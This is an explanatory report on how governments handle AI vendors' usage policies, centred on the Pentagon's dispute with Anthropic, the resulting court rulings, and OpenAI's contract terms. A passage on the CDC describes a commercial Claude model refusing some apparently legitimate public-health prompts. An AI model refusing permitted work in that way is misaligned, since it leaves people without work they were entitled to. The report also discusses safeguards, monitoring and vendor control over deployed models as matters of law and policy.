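# How governments accept, negotiate or override AI vendors' usage policies in public procurement

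## What a usage policy is and how it enters a government contract

A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is a vendor's list of permitted and forbidden uses of its product, which the customer's contract makes binding. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) models and cloud computing apply such policies to their customers in general, including governments. When a ministry, police force or army buys access to a language model, the paperwork therefore includes a private company's rules about what the state may do with it. Some governments have accepted those rules unchanged, while others have negotiated them, imposed their own terms or chosen a different supplier.

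Technology vendors commonly restrict how their products are used. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) gives the examples of limits on which countries and industries may use a product, and on its use by children. More broadly, it argues that contract negotiators now make the most consequential decisions about military and surveillance uses of AI, because no binding treaty covers AI as treaties cover aviation or nuclear technology.

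### What the policies forbid

Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, publishes one of the more detailed lists of banned uses. Its *Usage Policy* prohibits customers from using Claude to design, produce or test weapons, write software for targeting or fire control, or mount weapons on drones. They also may not use it to track a person's location, communications or associations without their consent. The policy also bans facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management. Read literally, these rules would prevent an army or a police force from using Claude for much of its core work.

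Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor its usage restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, provided that Anthropic judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. It announced an early set of exceptions in mid-2024, in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for instance to identify covert influence campaigns or give early warning of military activity. The bans on weapons work, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in place.

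OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a shorter policy. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit developing, procuring or using weapons; real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces; and predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on their traits or a profile. Any national security, law enforcement or intelligence use needs the company's review and approval. OpenAI can also grant a particular partner an exception to other rules, but only for the approved use and under the approved conditions.

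In a separate document, its Principles for National Security Partnerships, OpenAI says it will refuse mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions (including the use of force) without appropriate human judgment, and attempts to evade the law or legal oversight. The company does not exclude targeting work or offensive military operations as such. "Appropriate human judgment" requires people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other conditions of use, but not to decide on each action the system takes.

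Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no separate item on weapons. It forbids facilitating violence and tracking people without their consent, but Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services bars state and local police in the United States from using those services for any facial recognition. The code also bans inferring sensitive attributes such as nationality or age, but exempts public bodies that do so lawfully and answer to a fair and independent judiciary. An agency that meets these conditions needs no special permission under that rule, whereas a police force can get OpenAI's approval only by asking for it.

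### Limits on paper and limits in the product

A written prohibition is only one way a vendor can restrict a customer. An unusually full public account of how these restrictions fit together comes from the lawsuit Anthropic brought after the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War) designated the company a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August, describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. The first is training, which Anthropic uses to make the model follow human values and intentions more reliably. The second is a set of real-time safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. The third is the usage policy.

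Anthropic has less control over Claude Gov, its version for national security customers. The monitoring safeguard records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. The Pentagon must test and approve any replacement model before it is deployed. The usage policy for this work was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, though it still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. These facts come from declarations by Anthropic's staff. The government had good reason to contest them but offered no evidence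 against them.

A contractual limit here means a restriction that exists only as the customer's promise, with legal remedies if the customer breaks it. A technical limit is a restriction built into the product or service, such as a trained refusal, a filter or the power to cut off access. If the Pentagon had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, a trained refusal might have blocked some requests. But a model can hardly tell from a prompt whether a file of location records covers a few consenting volunteers or a whole city, and Anthropic might never have learned of the breach. Without that knowledge, its remedies of ending the contract or suing would have been of little use.

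A vendor's ability to enforce its usage policy depends heavily on where the model runs. A vendor that serves a model from its own cloud can keep control of the filters and suspend an account, while a vendor that hands over a copy for a closed network may keep neither power. When OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, it promoted its other safeguards and wrote that rival laboratories had "relied primarily on usage policies as their primary safeguards". In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman argues that if OpenAI really does keep full discretion over its filters under this cloud-only arrangement, the practical constraints on the government come from the system's architecture, and permission to use the system for any lawful purpose extends only as far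 as the filters allow.

A technical limit can also stop work that nobody meant to forbid. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using a general commercial model of Claude, although one tailored to government was available, and the model refused some of its prompts. The account by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California does not suggest that the CDC was breaking the usage policy. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with outside partners and the government to arrange access that suited the agency's mission and expertise. The court found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the fix.

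The cause of the refusals is less clear. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) attributes them to a rule against the word "pathogen", but gives no source, and the court did not go into such detail. Something like this is plausible, because Anthropic forbids work that would make a biological agent more transmissible or more resistant to countermeasures, and a laboratory studying an outbreak can ask much the same questions as someone hoping to cause one. The commentary's broader complaint, that built-in controls lack the context of the work they interrupt, is valid whatever caused the refusals.

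Better contract terms alone would not have helped the CDC. Even with an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a product for any lawful purpose regardless of the vendor's usage policy, the model would have kept refusing until someone changed the safeguards or supplied a different model. Anthropic now tells customers that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards through its verification programmes.

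### How the terms reach a public buyer

The simplest route is a direct contract between agency and vendor, though the starting terms vary. US federal agencies most commonly buy AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook. Part 12 covers goods and services already on the commercial market. As Tillipman explains in Washington Technology, the vendor's standard terms are then the default, and an agency that wants broader rights must ask for them and often pay extra. Part 15 gives officials far more room to negotiate, but the procedure is longer and more burdensome. An "other transaction" agreement falls outside the FAR and contains whatever terms the two sides agree on. The Pentagon used such agreements in 2025 for awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

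Agencies often get a model through a cloud company or reseller, without dealing with its maker. The Pentagon, for example, has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, which agreed to the usage policy. Typically, the vendor attaches its policy to the terms on which the cloud company or reseller offers the model. The agency accepts those terms when it places its order and is then responsible for the people it lets use the system. Anthropic's terms for customers using Claude through Google's cloud incorporated the policy by reference, reserved Anthropic's right to update it, and required customers to use "reasonable efforts" to make their own users comply (Anthropic, 2024).

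A usage policy can also reach an agency through central purchasing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the whole US government, negotiates master agreements with suppliers. An agency that orders under one inherits its terms and has little authority to change them, so it generally cannot override a usage policy that the agreement includes. When an agency switches on an AI feature in office software it already licenses, the existing agreement governs that feature too. An official who wants different AI terms has to reopen the whole agreement, so the vendor's standard commercial terms usually stay in place.

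An AI vendor is even further removed from the government when it supplies a contractor. Suppose a defence contractor builds Claude into a product and sells it to the Pentagon. The contractor has agreed to Anthropic's terms, but the Pentagon has agreed only to the contractor's. Anthropic's policy is also addressed to the end users of such products, but a contract does not ordinarily bind someone who never agreed to it. Unless the contractor repeats the restrictions in its own agreement with the government, the vendor can normally claim for a breach only against the contractor. Anthropic had such an arrangement in March 2026, when the Pentagon official Emil Michael wrote a risk assessment of the company that referred to Anthropic's terms of service in its "existing contract with our Prime contractor".

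### Which document prevails

An agency's contract may consist of a price schedule, the government's standard clauses, the vendor's licence and a usage policy that appears in the licence only as a link. An order-of-precedence clause ranks these documents, and the higher-ranked one prevails when two conflict. Suppose the government's terms permit every lawful use and the vendor's policy forbids facial recognition. The agency may use facial recognition where the law allows it if the government's terms rank higher, but not if the vendor's do.

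However, the ranking of documents matters only when they conflict. If the government's documents do not address the purposes for which the agency may use the product, the usage policy applies even if it ranks last. An any-lawful-use clause conflicts with the policy's limits on lawful uses, so the ranking then determines which prevails. The ranking cannot by itself settle what happens when a filter blocks a permitted use, because the filter is not a document. The contract therefore needs a term on who controls the filter.

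Governments already routinely refuse some commercial terms. The best-known example is the indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's losses. In the United States, the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, which an open-ended indemnity would do. The FAR's standard clause for commercial purchases therefore makes such a promise unenforceable against the government, even if an employee has clicked to accept the licence containing it. In 2018 the GSA adopted its own clause covering other terms, including automatic renewals and unilateral material changes by the vendor.

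That last item matters for usage policies because vendors keep rewriting them. OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries since February 2021, and Microsoft holds customers to the latest version of its code of conduct. A government that signs a multi-year contract without specifying which version of the policy applies may be bound by rules written after it signed.

Unlike an indemnity, a restriction on use, such as a promise not to use a model for targeting, commits no unappropriated money and so does not have the same legal defect. A government that dislikes the restriction therefore has to negotiate it away, override it or decline to buy. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms on the principle that a private company should not decide which lawful uses are off limits to the military. Tillipman replies that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, and that how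 far they can do so depends on the purchasing route, the type of contract and the negotiated terms.

### Four outcomes

A common set of labels makes it easier to compare cases from different countries. In a hypothetical example, a transport ministry wants a model to analyse road-camera footage, and the vendor's usage policy forbids tracking people without their consent. The police then ask the ministry to track one driver's car.

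| Outcome | The invented contract | May the ministry follow the car? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The ministry orders through a cloud marketplace and signs the vendor's terms unchanged. | No. It would be in breach. |
| Negotiated | The parties add a schedule that permits tracking of stolen vehicles under a judge's warrant. | Only if the car is stolen and a judge has signed. |
| Overridden | The ministry's terms permit every lawful use and rank above the vendor's policy, and the vendor signs. | Yes, if national law allows it. |
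| Replaced | The vendor refuses those terms, and the ministry buys from a second company that has no such ban. | Yes, if national law and the second company's other terms allow it. |

The labels describe what the parties agreed. Under the contract that overrides the policy, a filter could still block the request, and the ministry would need a further right to have the vendor remove the filter. A single dispute can also have several outcomes over time. For example, a government may accept a vendor's terms for some years, try to renegotiate them and then change supplier.

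Two more terms matter when a government buys from a foreign vendor. Digital sovereignty is a state's claim to decide how it uses the technology it depends on, without a foreign company or government being able to stop it. A foreign vendor's power to suspend an account clearly threatens that claim. An export control is a state's legal limit on sending goods, software or computing access to foreign users. Vendors also set their own geographical limits. Anthropic, for example, forbids its customers to give anyone access to Claude in violation of its policy on supported regions.

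## United States: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions for about two years before demanding that Anthropic remove them. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic sued in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

### Two years under restrictions

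US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints a court order that links this use to military operations. Anthropic's usage policy for military work never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example of such warfare, a system that identifies a military target by itself, decides that the target meets the criteria for an attack and launches the strike.

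The relationship grew despite these limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the GSA gave Claude the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified work. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to integrate AI across the department. A month later the GSA and Anthropic announced a deal to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The Pentagon's record shows no supply chain concern about the company before 2 March 2026.

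### The demand for every lawful use

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept an any-lawful-use clause covering the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), which summarises a later Anthropic filing, dates this demand to September. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

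On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand department policy in an AI strategy memorandum, which required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The requirement appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, a deal that kept Anthropic's two limits would have needed an exception to Hegseth's policy.

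Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, continued to negotiate between 4 December and 4 March, exchanging emails and draft contract language. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, describes these exchanges without reproducing the clauses, so it is hard to tell how far apart the last drafts were. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. On 15 January, Amodei sent a detailed explanation of the guardrails he was proposing. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

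### Each side's reasons

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Its objection to mass surveillance was also partly technical, since Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. But Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On that view, a promise to stay within the law is too weak a safeguard. The company added that giving up its limits on these uses would erode its founding purpose.

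The first of these reasons is one any manufacturer might give a customer about a product's limits. The argument about outdated law is a judgment on public policy, and the Pentagon's objection to it is stronger. The Pentagon held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a private company should not add to those limits. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them and who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

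The December proposal about real-time calls was one of two episodes that fed the fear of a veto. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage restrictions. Even so, a commander who must call a supplier before crossing one of its limits depends on the supplier's answer, so the problem Michael raised was real.

In the other episode, Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that media accounts in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir, a defence software company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The evidence before Lin did not show whether the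 executive had doubted Claude's ability to do the work, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

### Ultimatum, designation and removal order

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation would imply that Claude endangers the military,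 while invoking the Act would imply that the military needs it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation in his own post. He also barred every contractor, supplier or partner of the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unconnected with military work. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this wider ban.

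Civilian agencies responded immediately. The GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, the Treasury and the State Department began cancelling their use, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

The paperwork came afterwards. Michael finished a four-page risk assessment on 2 March, the first working day after the posts, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days and to extend the prohibition to contractors. (Lin dates this order to 5 March, Bot Mutiny to 6 March.)

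On the morning of 4 March, a day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had used two statutory powers, and the differences in their wording proved very important. Congress requires challenges to the two powers to be filed in different courts. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the powers were separate.

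| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, first enacted in 2011 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, enacted in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate |
| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade a system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate a product or its data |
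| What it covers | National security systems | Covered information technology products |
| Safeguards | Consultation with officials, a written determination and notice to Congress | A written determination, after notice to the supplier and a chance to respond; urgency can delay the notice |
| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. In California on 26 March, Lin suspended the § 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban. On 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. In Washington, the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a contained financial loss for one company against judicial management of military procurement during an active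 conflict. On 25 September the same three judges upheld the designation two to one.

### Whether an open restriction is a supply chain risk

Lin read § 3252 as a law about covert acts. Congress passed it out of concern that suppliers might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them by email. In Lin's view, asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms does not make a vendor a potential adversary.

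The D.C. Circuit was interpreting a differently worded provision, § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a person who manipulates a product to deny one of its functions can pose a supply chain risk under that provision without any bad motive. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this account, the relevant conduct is training Claude to refuse certain tasks.

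The majority reads the law very broadly. AI companies commonly train their models to refuse some requests, and a government user may well want to make one of them. If a trained refusal counts as manipulation whenever it denies the government a function, most AI suppliers pose a supply chain risk under the majority's definition. Their remaining protection is the law's other conditions, mainly that the exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure be reasonably available, but the majority applied those leniently too.

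Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate". Because the word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She concluded that the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She added that whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

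Judging by the statute's purpose, Henderson has the better argument. The text gives the majority some support, since Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs and wrote "any person" where the older law has "adversary", which suggests that it wanted the law to apply more broadly. But neither choice requires the word to cover a restriction that the supplier has disclosed and the customer has accepted for two years. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

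### Control over the model

Michael's risk assessment had rested largely on the fear that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war. He wrote that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour mid-operation if it thought someone had crossed its limits, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic's staff answered in the uncontested declarations described earlier that the company could not reach a deployed model or enforce its two limits by technical means.

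The government changed its position. On 17 March Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were telling Lin that the Pentagon's "true concern" was that Anthropic might secretly build its moral and policy judgments into a future version of Claude, not real-time access.

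Lin gave little weight to the risk that Anthropic could try to hide something in an update, because the Pentagon tests every new model and can reject it. Many other IT suppliers could try the same thing, so the risk was not unique to Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic has no remote "kill switch" but said the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic's training shapes each one.

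The two courts differ less on the technology than their results suggest. Both accept that Anthropic cannot interfere with a deployed model. Lin considered what the company could do to models already in use and the Pentagon's power to reject new ones, while the majority considered the Pentagon's continuing need for updates from a supplier it distrusts. That need is real, but no contract clause removes it. The government told Lin that Anthropic could alter a model in advance "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", and she reasonably concluded that signing the any-lawful-use clause would not have removed the supposed risk.

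The factual support for the majority's prediction is also weak in places. The D.C. Circuit wrote that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes only one such incident, at the CDC, which involved the commercial version and which Anthropic fixed. The majority also relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but Michael, in his own assessment, had called that use "clearly permitted" under the existing terms.

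At the hearing in May, the two judges in the majority had expressed the worry more simply. Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks would apply to any large language model. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, which left trust as the only thing that set Anthropic apart.

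### Alternatives and notice

Both laws allow an exclusion only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Hegseth stated that they were not. Lin found no evidence in the record that anyone had considered them, and Hegseth's letters to Congress left out the discussion of alternatives that § 3252 requires. An obvious alternative was to stop buying from Anthropic through ordinary procurement, with the help Amodei had offered. Lin also found a defect in the risk assessment. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write it, but Michael had written it while he was negotiating the contract.

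The government replied that ordinary procurement would not address contractors' use of Claude. That argument is stronger than most of the others, because contractors had built the model into products they sell to the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted a version of it, holding that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into each prime contractor's uses. In Lin's court, however, the argument had two problems. Michael's assessment does not mention it, and existing rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers that the government has barred.

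The government's lawyers also gave the § 3252 designation a much narrower scope than Hegseth's post had claimed. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for commercial work and for work for other federal agencies. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon told them not to under some other authority.

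The courts also disagreed about notice. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after suing. Lin held that the lack of earlier notice violated the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee. The government had shown no urgency, and a few days' notice would have let Anthropic correct Michael's central mistake about its access to deployed models. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own August 2026 decision requiring the government to notify the company Hesai before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

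The D.C. Circuit majority nevertheless held that the need to act quickly justified hearing Anthropic after the decision. The Pentagon sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. The majority considered any breach of the statute's notice rule harmless because Anthropic had by then made its case and Hegseth had rejected it. But by June Hegseth was defending a decision he had publicly called "final", and a supplier surely has a better chance of persuading an official before such an announcement than after it.

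### Speech or a contract term

Anthropic also argued that the government had punished it for its opinions, which the First Amendment forbids. Both courts agreed that Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety is protected speech and that the designation seriously harmed the company. They disagreed about what had caused the designation.

Katsas reasoned from the timeline, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had argued for safety restrictions since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million award in July 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas acknowledged that Hegseth's post was full of insults, but said its substance was a demand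 for access to Claude for every lawful purpose.

Lin used much the same chronology to reach the opposite conclusion. The two limits had been in place for two years without trouble, and the private talks stayed respectful. Nobody in the government raised a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. Michael wrote in his assessment that the risk grew because Anthropic was using the talks for "public relations" and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". His email of 4 March suggests that the Pentagon was ready to sign a contract with Anthropic just after calling it a threat.

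Timing cannot show whether the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal or its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both. The judges also applied slightly different legal tests. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial motive and, after finding that it was, required the government to show that it would have done the same without the speech. Michael's assessment is the strongest evidence on either side, since it is the government's own written explanation and counts press statements as part of the risk. Anthropic's refusal of the contract term explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but not the insults, the order to civilian agencies or the ban on all commercial dealings.

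Those last two measures were before Lin but not the D.C. Circuit, which reviewed only the exclusion under § 4713. A judge could consistently find that Trump and Hegseth's public campaign was retaliation and that the narrower exclusion was a procurement decision. That distinction does not fully reconcile the two rulings, because Lin also found retaliation in the formal § 3252 designation, which Hegseth made on the same day as the § 4713 exclusion and based on the same assessment.

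### Why both rulings can stand

The two courts' rulings do not formally conflict on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252, but held that they did not control a case under the broader law, which Congress had assigned to the D.C. Circuit alone. Neither court binds the other on the constitutional questions. Appeals from Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, where the government's appeal against her March injunction had been on hold until the Washington case was decided. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal against the August ruling too.

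Lin set aside the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and she barred the agencies that had carried out Trump's order from enforcing it. She did not require anyone to buy Claude: the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The § 4713 designation, however, remains in force, so the Pentagon can refuse contracts with Anthropic and bar its contractors from subcontracting Pentagon work to the company. Those contractors may still use Claude in work for other customers.

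Neither side got the contract it wanted. The Pentagon tried to override Anthropic's usage policy, failed to get the company's signature, and chose to replace it as a supplier. It could have done that in February by ending the agreement. The designation added a bar on subcontracting and a public label, which led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

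### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit (en banc). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the petition, Anthropic argues that the majority's reading of "manipulate" gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the required notice based on a single sentence about urgency, and that an American supplier now gets less procedural protection than an alleged foreign terrorist organisation. Finally, it objects that the majority found no retaliation despite the Pentagon's own words.

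Former CIA director Leon Panetta, a group of former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed in support of Anthropic, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not ruled by 20 November, when Samuel Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court may be more reluctant to intervene in military procurement than in other uses of executive power.

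### How far Claude had left military systems

The removal order's 180-day deadline passed at the start of September. The evidence conflicts on whether the Pentagon had completed the removal by then.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that after the designation, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and told contractors not to use the company as a subcontractor. But government lawyers opposing an injunction in California argued that Anthropic had "not had its federal contracts terminated yet". Lin accepted this and attributed it to her March order, which had restored the situation that existed before the ban. Her order never required the Pentagon to keep Claude, and the § 4713 designation gave the Pentagon a separate legal ground for removing it throughout.

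Meanwhile, other parts of the government were showing interest in Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and ten days later Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos at around the same time. If those reports are right, part of the department was adopting a new Anthropic model within weeks of the order to remove the old ones. The evidence shows at most that removal had begun and its deadline had passed, not that Claude was gone from military systems by autumn.

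## United States: the terms other suppliers accepted and the draft federal clause

On 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. It agreed to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes, a term Anthropic had refused, but said it had kept Anthropic's two limits and added a third. A week later the GSA published a draft clause that would have given a similar permission to every agency buying AI through the GSA. It dropped that permission in June after suppliers objected, and a third version of the clause took effect in October.

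### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI's three "red lines" for its work with the Pentagon rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems or for high-stakes automated decisions, such as those of a "social credit" system. These are company principles, and they bind the Pentagon only where the contract includes them. OpenAI published several of the contract's clauses on 28 February and two more, added by amendment, on 2 March.

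| Subject | What the published clause forbids | Does it go beyond existing law and policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No |
| Other high-stakes decisions | Taking over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | No |
| Surveillance (February) | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" the listed laws | Hardly |
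| Surveillance (March) | Intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially | Probably, for bought data |
| Domestic law enforcement | Any such use, except where the Posse Comitatus Act (which restricts the military's role in policing) and other laws permit it | No |

The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract differs most from Anthropic's position. Anthropic ruled out lethal autonomous warfare even where the law allowed it. OpenAI's clause applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes Department policy. If none of these required human control over a weapon that chooses and attacks targets, the clause would not stop the Pentagon from using OpenAI's model to direct it. The contract also cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, but only for its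 testing requirements, so a weapon that passed the tests would comply.

OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so loosening them later would not help the Pentagon. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) points to the phrase "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". That phrase makes OpenAI's reading hard to defend, because "applicable law" ordinarily means the law in force when someone acts. The published clauses give a date for only one policy, the 2023 directive. (The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" only identify the statutes, which Congress has since amended.) The sentence on human control has no date. A drafter who wanted to freeze the law would normally specify the version and add that later changes do not count. The unpublished parts of the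 contract may do so, but OpenAI presented the published text as "the relevant language".

The February text on surveillance had two gaps. It did not forbid monitoring that was constrained in some way, and it covered only "private information", which might not include records that anyone can buy. Anthropic had raised much the same concern about gaps in the law. The March amendment closes much of the second gap. It prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Existing law leaves agencies considerable room to buy such data, so the Pentagon seems to have promised more than the law required.

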